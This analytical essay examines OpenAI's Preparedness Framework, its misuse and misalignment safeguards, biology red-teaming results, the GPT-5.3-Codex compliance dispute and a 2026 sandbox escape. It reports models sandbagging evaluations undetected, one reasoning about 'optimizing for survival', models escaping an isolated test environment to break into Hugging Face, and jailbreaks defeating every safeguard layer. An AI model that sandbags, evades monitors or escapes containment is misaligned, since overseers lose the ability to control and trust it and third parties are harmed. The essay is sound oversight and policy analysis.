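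METR seems to have the stronger argument. The model card includes one indicative threshold, 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench, which is the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts with PhDs, or roughly the score of the third-best expert. A model could outscore most of these experts and still fall below the threshold, and OpenAI doesn't explain why such a model wouldn't meaningfully help a novice.

OpenAI also told METR that it decides whether a model is High through a holistic process that covers evaluation results, threat models, "available safeguards, and more". Mentioning safeguards here is odd because the Safeguards Report is supposed to cover them. The wording may be loose, since in the research paper the same phrase describes how OpenAI judges the overall risk of a release, where safeguards are relevant.

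The gpt-oss documents may be the fullest public account of a capability determination under the framework, but most of the extra detail concerns the premise that the tested model showed its full ability. They also specify the attacker more clearly, and the reviewers' comments led to better tests. Apart from that one threshold, they add little about how SAG uses scores to reach a finding.

### An automated intern and the self-improvement threshold

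To reach High in AI self-improvement, a model must have the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. In 2025 this seemed some way off. By September 2026, OpenAI had announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that completes clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

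In 2025, OpenAI could discount high scores because the tasks were short and the models did poorly on realistic work. OpenAI says its agents now succeed at some realistic research tasks that take people days, which weakens part of the reasoning in the o3 card. A "not High" finding would need other support, such as evidence that an intern's help is still worth much less than a mid-career engineer's.

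An intern needs someone to define the tasks, while a good mid-career engineer can take a vague problem and decide how to approach it. There is some evidence that the agents still needed human direction. OpenAI found that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

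The volume of agent work points toward High. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organization were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labor. On a simple reading, the High threshold requires one extra engineer-day per researcher-day. If agents did about a third as much work per hour as a good engineer, they would already supply that much on average.

OpenAI doesn't publish such an exchange rate, and the true one could be much lower. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Some of the agents' time presumably goes on failed attempts, and any count of engineer-days must subtract the time people spend steering the agents.

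Use also varied widely around the average. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, while the top tenth each used more than $7,000. The threshold refers to every researcher, so heavy use by a minority might not meet it. But the comparison is with 2024, so all the help researchers have gained from AI since then should count, including help they now take for granted.

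This is in one respect better evidence than the 2025 tests, because it comes from actual research at OpenAI rather than a proxy. But OpenAI cautions that it's unclear how simple measures, such as the amount of code, relate to research progress. It used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks had succeeded, and left out those with unclear outcomes. It says the figures fit many staff members' impression that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress". That is a weaker claim than saying the threshold has been reached, but it doesn't clearly rule that out.

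OpenAI's announcement does not connect the intern to the self-improvement threshold, and it mentions the Preparedness Framework only in relation to cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra, published three days earlier, does not discuss self-improvement either. It gives the model's Critical rating in cybersecurity and refers readers to the full system card for more. Neither document gives a reason for placing current models above or below the self-improvement threshold.

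Low scores on a self-improvement test would also be harder to trust for Astra than for o3. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could underperform in evaluations without its monitors detecting it. Astra did so in adversarial tests that pushed it to evade the monitors, and OpenAI found it better aligned overall than its predecessor. This isn't evidence that Astra held back on any capability test, but it does mean that a clean monitoring record cannot rule out deliberate underperformance.

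Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026), from a small technology site, criticized the intern announcement because OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and graded the result. The same objection applies to a threshold finding if outsiders can't see the criteria. METR's proposal for gpt-oss would partly address this by having OpenAI show the public or outside reviewers its concrete thresholds before running the evaluations. For self-improvement, OpenAI would have to decide in advance how much faster research must go, and by what measure, before its agents count as equivalent to giving every researcher a mid-career engineer.

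## How the Safeguards Report argues that misuse is sufficiently prevented

Once SAG finds that a model has High capability, staff have to argue in a Safeguards Report that people who want to cause severe harm with the model are unlikely to succeed. They can no longer justify releasing it by pointing to low scores on capability tests.

### From routes to harm to residual risk

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI staff choose safeguards for a deployment by listing the plausible ways the severe harm could come about and picking existing or new safeguards to address each one. For each safeguard, they then choose a way to measure how well it works and an efficacy threshold, which is the result it has to achieve.

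One route to harm might be a novice asking a chatbot why a dangerous experiment failed. Staff might rely on a monitor to block such answers and require tests to show that it catches at least 95% of them (an invented figure). Another route is the same novice opening a new account after a ban. The monitor's catch rate doesn't measure that risk, so staff would need identity checks and a test of how many accounts a determined person can open unnoticed. OpenAI uses a similar method for the security controls that protect a model from theft. It deals separately with harm by a misaligned model acting on its own.

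The Safeguards Report should list the routes to harm and match each one with safeguards and security controls. It should also describe how effective the safeguards are, assess the residual risk, and state any notable limitations of the information.

Efficacy thresholds are missing from that list. Staff must set them when they choose safeguards, but OpenAI does not explicitly require the report to state or justify them. OpenAI also doesn't say that staff must finalize them before testing, as it does for the indicative thresholds on capability tests. A report that gave a monitor's catch rate as 84%, without stating the rate staff had required, would arguably meet the written requirements.

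OpenAI asks staff to address "all plausible known vectors" of severe harm, but they do not have to show that their list of vectors is complete. The same is true of the threat models behind the capability tests. A report can therefore meet the requirements and still omit the route an attacker takes.

### Three claims about malicious users

The Safeguards Report must sufficiently address each route to misuse with at least one of three claims. An appendix to the framework suggests safeguards and evidence for each claim.

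| Claim | What staff would have to show | Examples of safeguards | Suggested evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model | Refusal training, removal of dangerous knowledge, training against jailbreaks | Red-teamers' success for the resources they spend; jailbreaks found in past deployments; results of jailbreak bounties and benchmarks |
| Usage monitoring | Monitors stop or catch malicious users before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale | Automated monitors, blocked answers, human investigators, bans | Accuracy of each monitor under attack; response times of human teams; time taken to fix a known jailbreak; testers' success in opening accounts unnoticed |
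| Trust-based access | The people who get access will not use it for severe harm | Identity checks, vetted customers, limits that vary by user | Gradual release to wider groups, with careful monitoring for abuse |

Red-teamers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Measuring their success against the resources they use is probably the most useful test of robustness, because someone with enough time and skill can jailbreak almost any model. If 20 specialists need a month to find one working jailbreak, that is some evidence of who could find the next one.

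Counting the jailbreaks in past deployments is weaker evidence. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes AI Lab Watch, doubts that the count shows much about a sophisticated team trying to jailbreak a new model repeatedly. He thinks it might make sense for harms that need a hundred teams, but not for harms where even one team is too many. One team seems to be enough to cause severe biological harm.

The usage monitoring claim covers cases where the model does help an attacker. It depends on timing, because banning a user does not take back answers the model has already given. Monitoring works best when an attacker needs many answers over a long period and leaves evidence of misuse while collecting them.

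OpenAI proposes less evidence for trust-based access than for the other safeguards. The only test it suggests is gradual release with monitoring, so the evidence that users can be trusted comes largely from the monitors. A stronger test might have red-teamers pose as legitimate researchers and apply for access. The framework doesn't rule this out, since it describes all its examples as illustrations and warns that many of the techniques need more research.

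A single claim can be enough for a given route. For example, a company might release a model that answers every question if it trusted all its users, or release a model to everyone if nobody could jailbreak it. Stein-Perlman considers the suggested paths valid in principle.

### What SAG has to consider

OpenAI lists four things on which SAG bases its judgment of whether the safeguards are sufficient:

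- the model's level of capability, from the Capabilities Report
- the risks of severe harm described in the threat model, with expert advice where needed
- the safeguards and their effectiveness, from the Safeguards Report
- the baseline risk from other developers' models that have crossed the same thresholds, including any public evidence of how those developers protect them

SAG can then recommend deployment if it is confident that the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk, though OpenAI doesn't say how confident it has to be. If SAG is unsure how well the safeguards work, it can ask for further tests. If it finds them insufficient, it can recommend stronger safeguards or different terms of release, such as limiting access to vetted customers. OpenAI says SAG will try to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible.

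The baseline matters because a safeguard does less good if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Suppose a rival releases an equally capable model with no protections. Strict refusals by OpenAI's model would still inconvenience legitimate biologists, while a terrorist could simply use the rival's. In a section on marginal risk, OpenAI therefore allows itself to adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

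1. OpenAI assesses that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to validate this.

Stein-Perlman welcomes the clause, mainly because of the promise of public disclosure. He doesn't trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its rivals, but he thinks the clause could make it easier for the company to admit that its safeguards are inadequate, if they ever are.

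Weak safeguards can meet the condition about staying more protective if the rival's are weaker. If the rival's safeguards stop 10% of attacks, for example, safeguards that stop 20% would be enough. Limiting the danger therefore depends mostly on the condition about overall risk, which OpenAI assesses itself. That assessment is hard because a second poorly protected model can add risk even when the first is just as capable. An attacker banned from one service could turn to the other, or use each to check the other's answers.

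SAG considers the baseline risk in every decision about safeguards, even when OpenAI doesn't invoke the adjustment clause. SAG could therefore find safeguards sufficient partly because rival models are already dangerous, and OpenAI might not regard that as an "adjustment" it has to announce. The framework would be stricter if the three conditions applied whenever the baseline risk affected the outcome.

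### When one attack beats several layers

Developers usually combine safeguards so that an attack has to get past all of them. Suppose a model's refusals fail against 5% of attempts to get dangerous help, an automated monitor misses 10%, and human review misses 20% (all invented figures). If the failures are independent, 0.1% of attempts get past every layer (5% × 10% × 20%).

It is optimistic to assume that the safeguards fail independently, because the monitor may also miss a request that looks harmless enough to get past the model's refusals. Suppose that 5% of attempts get past the refusals, the monitor misses 60% of those, and human review misses 50% of the attempts that the monitor missed. The share that succeeds is then 0.05 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.015, or 1.5%. That is 150 out of 10,000 attempts, 15 times as many as under the independence assumption.

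Testing each layer separately might not reveal the difference. The monitor could miss 60% of the 500 attempts that beat the refusals and only about 7% of the other 9,500, for an overall miss rate of 10%. A Safeguards Report that gave the failure rates as 5%, 10% and 20% would be accurate in both cases. Testers have to attack the whole system at once to find out which case applies. OpenAI requires a way to measure each safeguard but does not explicitly require testing them all together, although it has run such tests.

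The difference matters more when an attacker keeps trying. An attacker with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt needs about 690 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once, while one with a 1.5% chance needs about 46. These figures assume that attempts are independent and that nobody bans the attacker. Bans would reduce the risk, but an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak, a method that works on a wide range of harmful questions, can reuse it instead of starting afresh each time.

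### Biology safeguards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published in July, includes a public summary of the internal Safeguards Report, as does OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published three weeks later. OpenAI left out details that might help attackers.

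The threat model covers harm by novices who get help with a known biological threat, as in the High threshold, and by experts who get such help. OpenAI says it addressed the risk from experts before launch, although the threshold doesn't cover it.

OpenAI worked with outside experts to identify the steps an attacker would have to complete, and marked those where failure would seriously slow the attacker down and where AI could help most. It concluded that an attacker would have to question the model persistently for weeks or months. Much of the case for the safeguards depends on this conclusion, because if an attacker needs a long series of useful answers to cause harm, OpenAI can tolerate occasionally failing to block one and has time to notice and ban the user.

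OpenAI trained the model to refuse all requests for help with weapons and never to give detailed, actionable help with biology that has both beneficial and dangerous uses. It also runs a two-stage automated check on all traffic. A fast classifier detects whether a conversation concerns biology, and if it does, a slower reasoning model determines whether the answer is safe to show. Automated systems and human reviewers also look for accounts to ban, and OpenAI may report extreme cases to the police. OpenAI set up a team to fix jailbreaks found after launch and a bounty program to encourage people to report them.

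OpenAI summed up the case in three claims that differ slightly from those in the framework: robustness, enforcement and access control. Robustness appears in both, and enforcement corresponds to the framework's usage monitoring. But access control here means preventing the theft of a version of the model that doesn't refuse, not checking whether users are trustworthy. OpenAI was still building a program to give vetted life scientists a less restricted version, and listed that program as a possible source of remaining risk.

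| Test | ChatGPT agent | GPT-5 (reasoning version) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to difficult prompts written by biology red-teamers | 88% | 92% |
| Safe responses to risky prompts resembling real traffic | 97% | 96% |
| Biology conversations that the classifier caught | 96% | Not retested |
| Dangerous content that the reasoning monitor caught, on a deliberately hard test | 84% | Not retested |
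| Specialist red-teamers | 16 people; 16 of 179 submissions exceeded internal risk thresholds | 19 people; 46 reports in about 380 hours, 3 of them practically useful for weapons |
| FAR.AI, an AI safety research group | 40 hours; three partial vulnerabilities | 80 hours; several partial vulnerabilities, and a possible full bypass with much worse answers |
| UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body | Seven universal attacks, all fixed | Several jailbreaks of the model, one of which beat every layer |

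For ChatGPT agent, the model alone gave an unsafe response to 12% of the red-teamers' prompts, and the reasoning monitor missed 16% of the dangerous content in its own test. These figures can't be multiplied to get an overall failure rate, because OpenAI used different test sets for the model and the monitor. The monitor's test set was also unusually hard, since it included jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version of the monitor. Compared with the product of the two figures, about 2%, the true rate could be much lower for ordinary attempts and higher for attackers who adapt to the defenses.

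The layers may also fail together. OpenAI used the same taxonomy of dangerous biology to train the model, build the monitoring and pick out accounts for review. If the taxonomy wrongly classed some kind of help as harmless, all three would probably let it through. FAR.AI warned that ChatGPT agent's defenses relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, which could be a single point of failure. But it also found the system more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

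The attacks on the whole system are therefore more informative than the scores for each layer. OpenAI gave UK AISI much more than an attacker would have, including prototypes of the safeguards, internal policies on biological misuse and the monitors' reasoning. It also let the testers switch off some protections to examine the others. UK AISI found seven universal attacks on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and dealing with them took four rounds of attacks and fixes. Outsiders without this inside knowledge might not have found the same attacks, but they show that the first design had serious gaps.

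OpenAI came closest to measuring attackers' success against the resources they used in its tests of GPT-5. The 19 red-teamers, all with doctorates in biology, spent about eight hours on each jailbreak they reported. Only three reports contained specific information that OpenAI considered practically useful for developing a weapon, an average of roughly 127 hours of work per useful report. OpenAI says its monitor would have blocked all three. In a separate campaign run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, participants made 28,367 attempts and produced 277 high-quality jailbreaks, a success rate of 0.98%. OpenAI checked 60 of them and found that the monitor would have blocked 58 and that the other two were grading errors.

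This is good evidence that the monitor catches most of what gets past the model. The main exception is the UK AISI jailbreak that defeated every layer. When GPT-5 came out, OpenAI said it was still fixing this jailbreak, and argued that anyone developing the attack would have triggered many flags and eventually been banned. So the case for release depended partly on enforcement.

There was less evidence about enforcement. OpenAI ran two days of red-team traffic for ChatGPT agent through its review process, which flagged every active red-teamer, and staff banned their accounts. But people paid to attack a product all day are easier to spot than someone who asks a few careful questions a week. GPT-5 brought a new difficulty because OpenAI offered it to developers who build their own products on the model. OpenAI may not know whether a dangerous request comes from the developer or from one of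 the developer's customers. It gave developers a way to label individual users and reserved the right to cut off developers who declined to use it.

OpenAI also tested whether ChatGPT agent, with its safeguards on, helped novices. Contractors with scientific training outside biology had an hour to take a quiz about producing one of two biological agents. On one quiz, they averaged 50.5% with the model and 44.7% without it. On the other, they averaged 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it. OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect, and concluded that there wasn't one.

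That conclusion seems fair, but OpenAI later cites the result as showing a low risk that users could piece together dangerous information bit by bit, which is more than the study can support. An hour-long quiz is weak evidence about an attacker who, according to OpenAI's threat model, would keep trying for weeks or months. The study could also have missed a moderate benefit.

Outside opinion of the ChatGPT agent safeguards was mixed. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, called the approach industry-leading and praised the precautionary High rating and the extensive external testing. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* considered the refusals and the monitor moderately robust, but thought sophisticated users might be better at bypassing them than the tests implied. It also pointed out that nobody knew how hard it would be to find new vulnerabilities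 after OpenAI had fixed the ones testers found. Testing the repaired system again would show this, and OpenAI said it would give UK AISI the updated version for further testing.

### The same defenses around a stronger model

By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was much more capable in biology than ChatGPT agent had been. It scored 48% on TroubleshootingBench, well above OpenAI's indicative threshold, and SecureBio recorded its highest scores to date on a virology test. Jailbreaking Astra is therefore likely to give an attacker more useful help than jailbreaking ChatGPT agent did, so the same safeguard failure rate leaves more residual risk.

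OpenAI still bases its biology safeguards for general users on the argument it made in 2025. It is less concerned about a single answer slipping past one layer, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help at several steps. Refusals, blocks and bans are meant to create "meaningful friction". To test the safeguards, OpenAI developed three detailed scenarios, each with a different pathogen and type of attacker, and showed them to selected outsiders. It has also begun preparing safeguards for a Critical rating in biology. Against cyberattacks, OpenAI similarly combines refusals, classifiers and later detection.

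Much of the red-teaming is now automated. According to NeuralTrust, a security vendor, OpenAI reported using more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor. For Astra, OpenAI gave automated attackers several attempts and counted the model as successful only if it withstood all of them. This measure fits a threat model of persistent attackers better than a success rate per prompt does. The attackers differed considerably from those OpenAI had used in training, and Astra withstood them better than earlier models did. These tests covered only one layer of the safeguards, the model itself, without the classifiers.

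### How much protection is enough

The only numerical target in the 2025 summaries is for the classifier that detects biology conversations. OpenAI tuned it to catch at least 95% of them, and it caught 96%. But the classifier only selects conversations for closer review. OpenAI reports the 84% catch rate of the reasoning monitor, which checks whether an answer is dangerous, but not the rate it required. It also mentions "internal thresholds" for the red-teamers' submissions but doesn't publish them.

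In both 2025 system cards, OpenAI describes residual risk only in words. It acknowledges that someone might discover a new universal jailbreak after launch, but considers this risk sufficiently minimized because such jailbreaks are hard to find, people who look for them may be banned, and OpenAI expects to learn of publicly discovered ones and respond. The last reason is the weakest, since an attacker who found a jailbreak would have good reason to keep it secret, and OpenAI would then have to notice the attack in its own traffic.

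OpenAI could in principle estimate how often misuse would cause severe harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 people a year make a serious attempt, 10% of them find a jailbreak that keeps working, half of those avoid a ban for long enough, and 1 in 200 of those goes on to cause severe harm. The expected number of events is then 20 × 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.005 = 0.005 a year, or one every 200 years. If instead twice as many found a jailbreak, nobody was banned in time and 1 in 100 succeeded, which are also invented numbers, it would be 0.04 a year, or one every 25 years. OpenAI could probably estimate few of these inputs with much confidence, but the calculation would still show which assumptions matter most and give SAG a specific claim to accept or reject.

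Stein-Perlman's objection that the framework sets no level of assurance is about this gap. AI Lab Watch argues that the phrase "sufficiently minimize" could serve as the standard for any dangerous capability. The High threshold in biology is similarly vague. OpenAI doesn't say whether a High model would enable 0.01% of novices to create a threat or all of them, and the answer would greatly change the estimate above.

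OpenAI does not address Stein-Perlman directly, but its framework offers a possible reply. OpenAI plans to tailor safeguards to the risks of each deployment, and says that its examples are not a checklist. A fixed requirement, such as a monitor that catches 95% of dangerous answers, could be excessive for a model that only vetted vaccine researchers can use. The same monitor would be useless for a model with downloadable weights, because users could run the model without it.

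This is a good reason not to prescribe particular safeguards, but a much weaker reason not to say how much risk may remain, because OpenAI could hold that level constant while the safeguards vary. It could also define the standard by effort, for example that a team of 20 specialists working for 500 hours should find no attack that gets past every layer of safeguards and still yields useful answers. The framework already requires staff to choose efficacy thresholds for each deployment, so publishing some of them would not force OpenAI to use the same safeguards everywhere.

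Stein-Perlman thinks the stakes are lower when OpenAI runs a model on its own servers, because he expects small-scale misuse to come to light before large-scale misuse, and OpenAI could then withdraw the model. That makes an undefined standard more tolerable for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 than it would be for downloadable weights. This reasoning is less reassuring in biology, where the first successful misuse could already be severe.

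## How the framework handles harm by a misaligned model

A misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could also cause severe harm without any malicious user, such as by breaking into computer systems or sabotaging research. Account bans and identity checks do little against this threat, which can arise inside OpenAI before any customer has used the model.

OpenAI's 2023 framework dealt with misalignment in one sentence, which AI Lab Watch found "very frustrating". OpenAI asked for dependable evidence that a model with critical capabilities would not start critically risky tasks unless told to, but didn't say how to determine whether it would. The 2025 version gives staff five claims to choose from and suggests evidence for each.

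### The five claims

Staff have to cover every plausible known route by which a misaligned model could cause severe harm. As with misuse, OpenAI accepts a single claim for a route if it addresses that route sufficiently.

| Claim | What staff would have to show | Examples of safeguards | Suggested evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of autonomous capability | The model cannot carry out the harmful task by itself | None, since this is a question of capability | Tests of long-range autonomy |
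| Value alignment | The model applies human values in new situations without instructions, and shows very few signs of deception or scheming | Training in values that carry over to new settings; methods that steer the model's internal processing | Red-teamers' attempts to provoke harmful actions; no significant failures in past deployments |
| Instruction alignment | The model follows even vague instructions, and those instructions rule out severe harm | Training to follow detailed rules and to estimate its own uncertainty | Large-scale use or realistic tests, with no lies to users or attempts to escape |
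| System oversight | AI monitors and people detect and stop harmful actions | Monitors; human approval of actions; logs that nobody can edit | Red-teamers posing as a hostile agent; how reliably and quickly people act on warnings |
| System architecture | The model lacks the access or persistence it would need to do harm | Limits on internet access, credentials, files and memory | Attacks on these protections; tests of whether the model can get past weaker versions of them |

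The two alignment claims are about what the model would try to do. Oversight and architecture have to work even if the model tries to do harm. OpenAI suggests testing oversight on that assumption by letting red-teamers train an agent to be as hostile as they like. Such a test is useful because its result doesn't depend on trusting the model.

AI Lab Watch is "very concerned" about both alignment claims. It argues that watching a model's behavior can't provide strong evidence that it isn't scheming, because a scheming model could take catastrophic actions so rarely that none occur during testing. Evidence from past deployments is even weaker, since much of it concerns earlier models.

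Some arithmetic supports the objection. Suppose testers watch a model carry out 30,000 tasks and see no harmful action. If the tests resemble real use, the testers can be 95% confident that the true rate of harmful actions is below about 1 in 10,000 (approximately 3 divided by the number of tasks). A company whose agents carry out a million tasks a day could still face up to about 100 harmful actions a day. The calculation sets no limit if the model behaves better whenever it recognizes a test.

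AI Lab Watch thinks the oversight and architecture claims could be good, but without more detail it expects OpenAI's assessments of them to have deep flaws. It also complains that the section on misalignment barely considers models that work against their own safeguards. OpenAI lists this ability as "undermining safeguards" in its Research Categories, with examples such as colluding with monitors and planting flaws in safety code. If staff discover it in a High or Critical model, the case for the safeguards must hold up against it. This requirement applies only if staff discover the ability, and they are most likely to miss it in a model that is good at deceiving its monitors.

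### An inability argument among the safeguards

The claim that a model lacks autonomous capability is another inability argument rather than a safeguard. In 2025, OpenAI expected that it would eventually be unable to make arguments of this kind. Once a model is rated High in cybersecurity, staff can't argue that it is bad at hacking, but they can still argue that it couldn't complete an attack without a person directing it.

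The argument is sound in principle, because a model that loses track of its plan after an hour is unlikely to run a covert operation for a week, whatever its values. But the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for an ordinary "not High" finding, because the argument depends on the model's long-range autonomy. OpenAI defines this as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long series of actions sufficient for a High-level threat such as a cyberattack.

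Long-range autonomy is also a Research Category. OpenAI uses these categories for capabilities that need more work before anyone can measure them rigorously, or that cause no direct harm but could weaken other safeguards. OpenAI says its threat models for autonomy are not yet mature enough for the scrutiny that Tracked Categories get. Staff therefore don't have to test every covered model for autonomy. As AI Lab Watch points out, OpenAI's promise to publish evaluations doesn't cover Research Categories either.

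Ten months later, OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it still had no robust evaluations or thresholds for long-range autonomy. It had to "lean on" proxies such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model completes through the command line.

Apollo Research tested a near-final version of GPT-5.3-Codex on sabotage tasks. The model averaged 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2, and beat human experts in machine learning. Apollo noted that such gains may reduce confidence in safety arguments that rely mainly on a model's inability to cause harm. But the tasks were short and included explicit instructions to commit sabotage, so the results don't show that the model could plan sabotage itself or keep it hidden for weeks.

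Apollo also found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology. In some cases the model reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. If it did the same in a test of autonomy, staff who wanted to claim that the model lacked autonomous capabilities might take its low score as evidence.

### Two rules on when the report is due

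OpenAI deals with the timing of these safeguards in two places in the framework, and the two do not match.

| | Table of Tracked Categories | Table of Research Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | High in cybersecurity | High or Critical in any Tracked Category |
| Type of deployment | Large-scale internal deployment | Not specified |
| What is due | Misalignment safeguards that meet the High standard | A "misalignment" safeguards report |
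| Where long-range autonomy comes in | In the description of the risk | As the heading of the entry |

The difference affects models that OpenAI has released, such as ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, which it treated as High in biology but not in cybersecurity. Neither needed misalignment safeguards under the rule for Tracked Categories, but both needed a report under a literal reading of the other rule.

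But the other rule appears in the entry for long-range autonomy, in a column headed "potential response", so OpenAI may have meant it to apply only to models that have long-range autonomy as well as a High or Critical capability. Before the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, AI Lab Watch had read the cybersecurity rule as "probably" requiring misalignment safeguards, but added in a footnote that they might be required only if the model also had long-range autonomy.

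OpenAI also does not define "large-scale". This matters less than it did in 2025, because OpenAI's researchers now use agents so heavily that the deployment is large by any ordinary standard.

The rules on AI self-improvement have a stranger gap. The table of Tracked Categories requires only security controls for a model that reaches High in that category. Such a model would do a lot of research inside the company, possibly including work on its own safeguards, so it would have unusual opportunities for sabotage. AI Lab Watch wanted internal use of these models to trigger misalignment safeguards too, which seems right.

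### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The wording became a practical problem on 5 February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model to pass the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had High cybersecurity capability, but treated it as High because it could not rule that out. OpenAI's staff were also using the model. OpenAI published a summary of its Safeguards Report on misuse, but no equivalent for misalignment.

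The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the misalignment safeguards its framework required. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, explained that the allegation mattered legally because SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026, requires major AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them. The law also prohibits misleading statements about compliance.

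OpenAI rejected the allegation and said it was confident that it had complied with the law. In the system card, it had already called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it meant to require the safeguards only when a model has High cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy, or a tendency to steal its own weights or sabotage research.

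The words "in conjunction with" appear in the risk column of the framework's cybersecurity entry. One risk is a larger volume of cyberattacks. The other is that a model with long-range autonomy could get past OpenAI's technical controls and leave the company unable to track or reduce any other risk. Misalignment safeguards mainly address the second risk, so it makes some sense to require them only when the model has the autonomy to create it.

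But the column of requirements contains no such condition. OpenAI's reading also makes the first of the five claims almost pointless, because staff could hardly argue that a model lacks long-range autonomy in a report that is due only when the model has it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The literal reading seems stronger, but AI Lab Watch's earlier uncertainty suggests that OpenAI did not invent the ambiguity after the fact.

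It matters which reading is right, even though staff could have relied on a lack of autonomy in either case. If the report is due, staff have to set out their evidence, its limitations and the residual risk, and SAG has to be confident in the result before it recommends deployment. On OpenAI's reading, staff can skip all of this as long as they have not found long-range autonomy.

OpenAI also applied opposite standards of proof within one system card. It assumed that GPT-5.3-Codex was High in cybersecurity because it could not rule this out, but assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of such autonomy. OpenAI had no robust test that could rule out long-range autonomy, so if it had been as cautious there, it would probably have had to write the report.

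The evidence on autonomy was mixed. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.3-Codex's success in simulated network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on hard cyber tasks over tens of hours. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove a lack of autonomy when its previous, less advanced model already led benchmarks for autonomous work. But the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios in a test by the security company Irregular.

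An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including SAG, had confirmed that GPT-5.3-Codex did not demonstrate long-range autonomy. The system card does not include that finding, and the only conclusion about the model that OpenAI attributes to SAG in the card is that the safeguards against cyber misuse were sufficient. Outsiders therefore know SAG's view on the disputed point only from a press statement that did not include its reasons.

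In the same card, OpenAI said it had been monitoring its internal use of Codex models for five months, but the monitors reviewed actions only after the model had taken them. OpenAI conceded that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment, though it thought the results suggested a low propensity for misalignment. If a report had been due, staff would have had to rely on a claim other than oversight, most obviously lack of autonomy.

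SB 53 allows penalties that could reach millions of dollars. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Nolan (2026) returned to the dispute in July, in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, and mentioned no ruling or fine.

OpenAI promised to make its meaning explicit in future versions of the Preparedness Framework. Its May 2026 governance framework covers internal deployment only "in some cases" where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight, and OpenAI does not say there which cases.

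### Where the monitors were not running

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal cybersecurity evaluations escaped an environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face's systems. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was already monitoring many of its frontier training runs and a large majority of its internal coding agents. It was not running those monitors on the evaluations involved, and it had not applied several of the protections it uses for customers.

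The framework's suggested evidence for oversight focuses on how well monitors detect hostile agents and how quickly people respond. Staff could do well on both measures and still leave some of the company's activity unmonitored. A report that relies on oversight therefore also needs to list every setting in which the model can act and which protections apply in each.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at catching this type of behavior, so a different kind of misbehavior would be a harder test.

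The framework asks for evidence that people reliably understand and act on warnings from monitors. In this case the warning came from staff, and the company failed to act on it in time. An OpenAI team noticed some of the unauthorized activity in late May, but its significance was not apparent to the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July.

In a new test that OpenAI's investigation based on the incident, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software. OpenAI lists the record of past deployments as possible evidence of value alignment, but this result suggests that a clean record with customers may be weak evidence of how the same model will behave in a research environment without those instructions and software.

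The system architecture claim held up worst. A group of state attorneys general wrote in a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026) that OpenAI had "failed to confirm" that its test environment was isolated. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the environment. Both statements could be true, because a model that is more capable or more persistent than the testers may find a way out that they missed.

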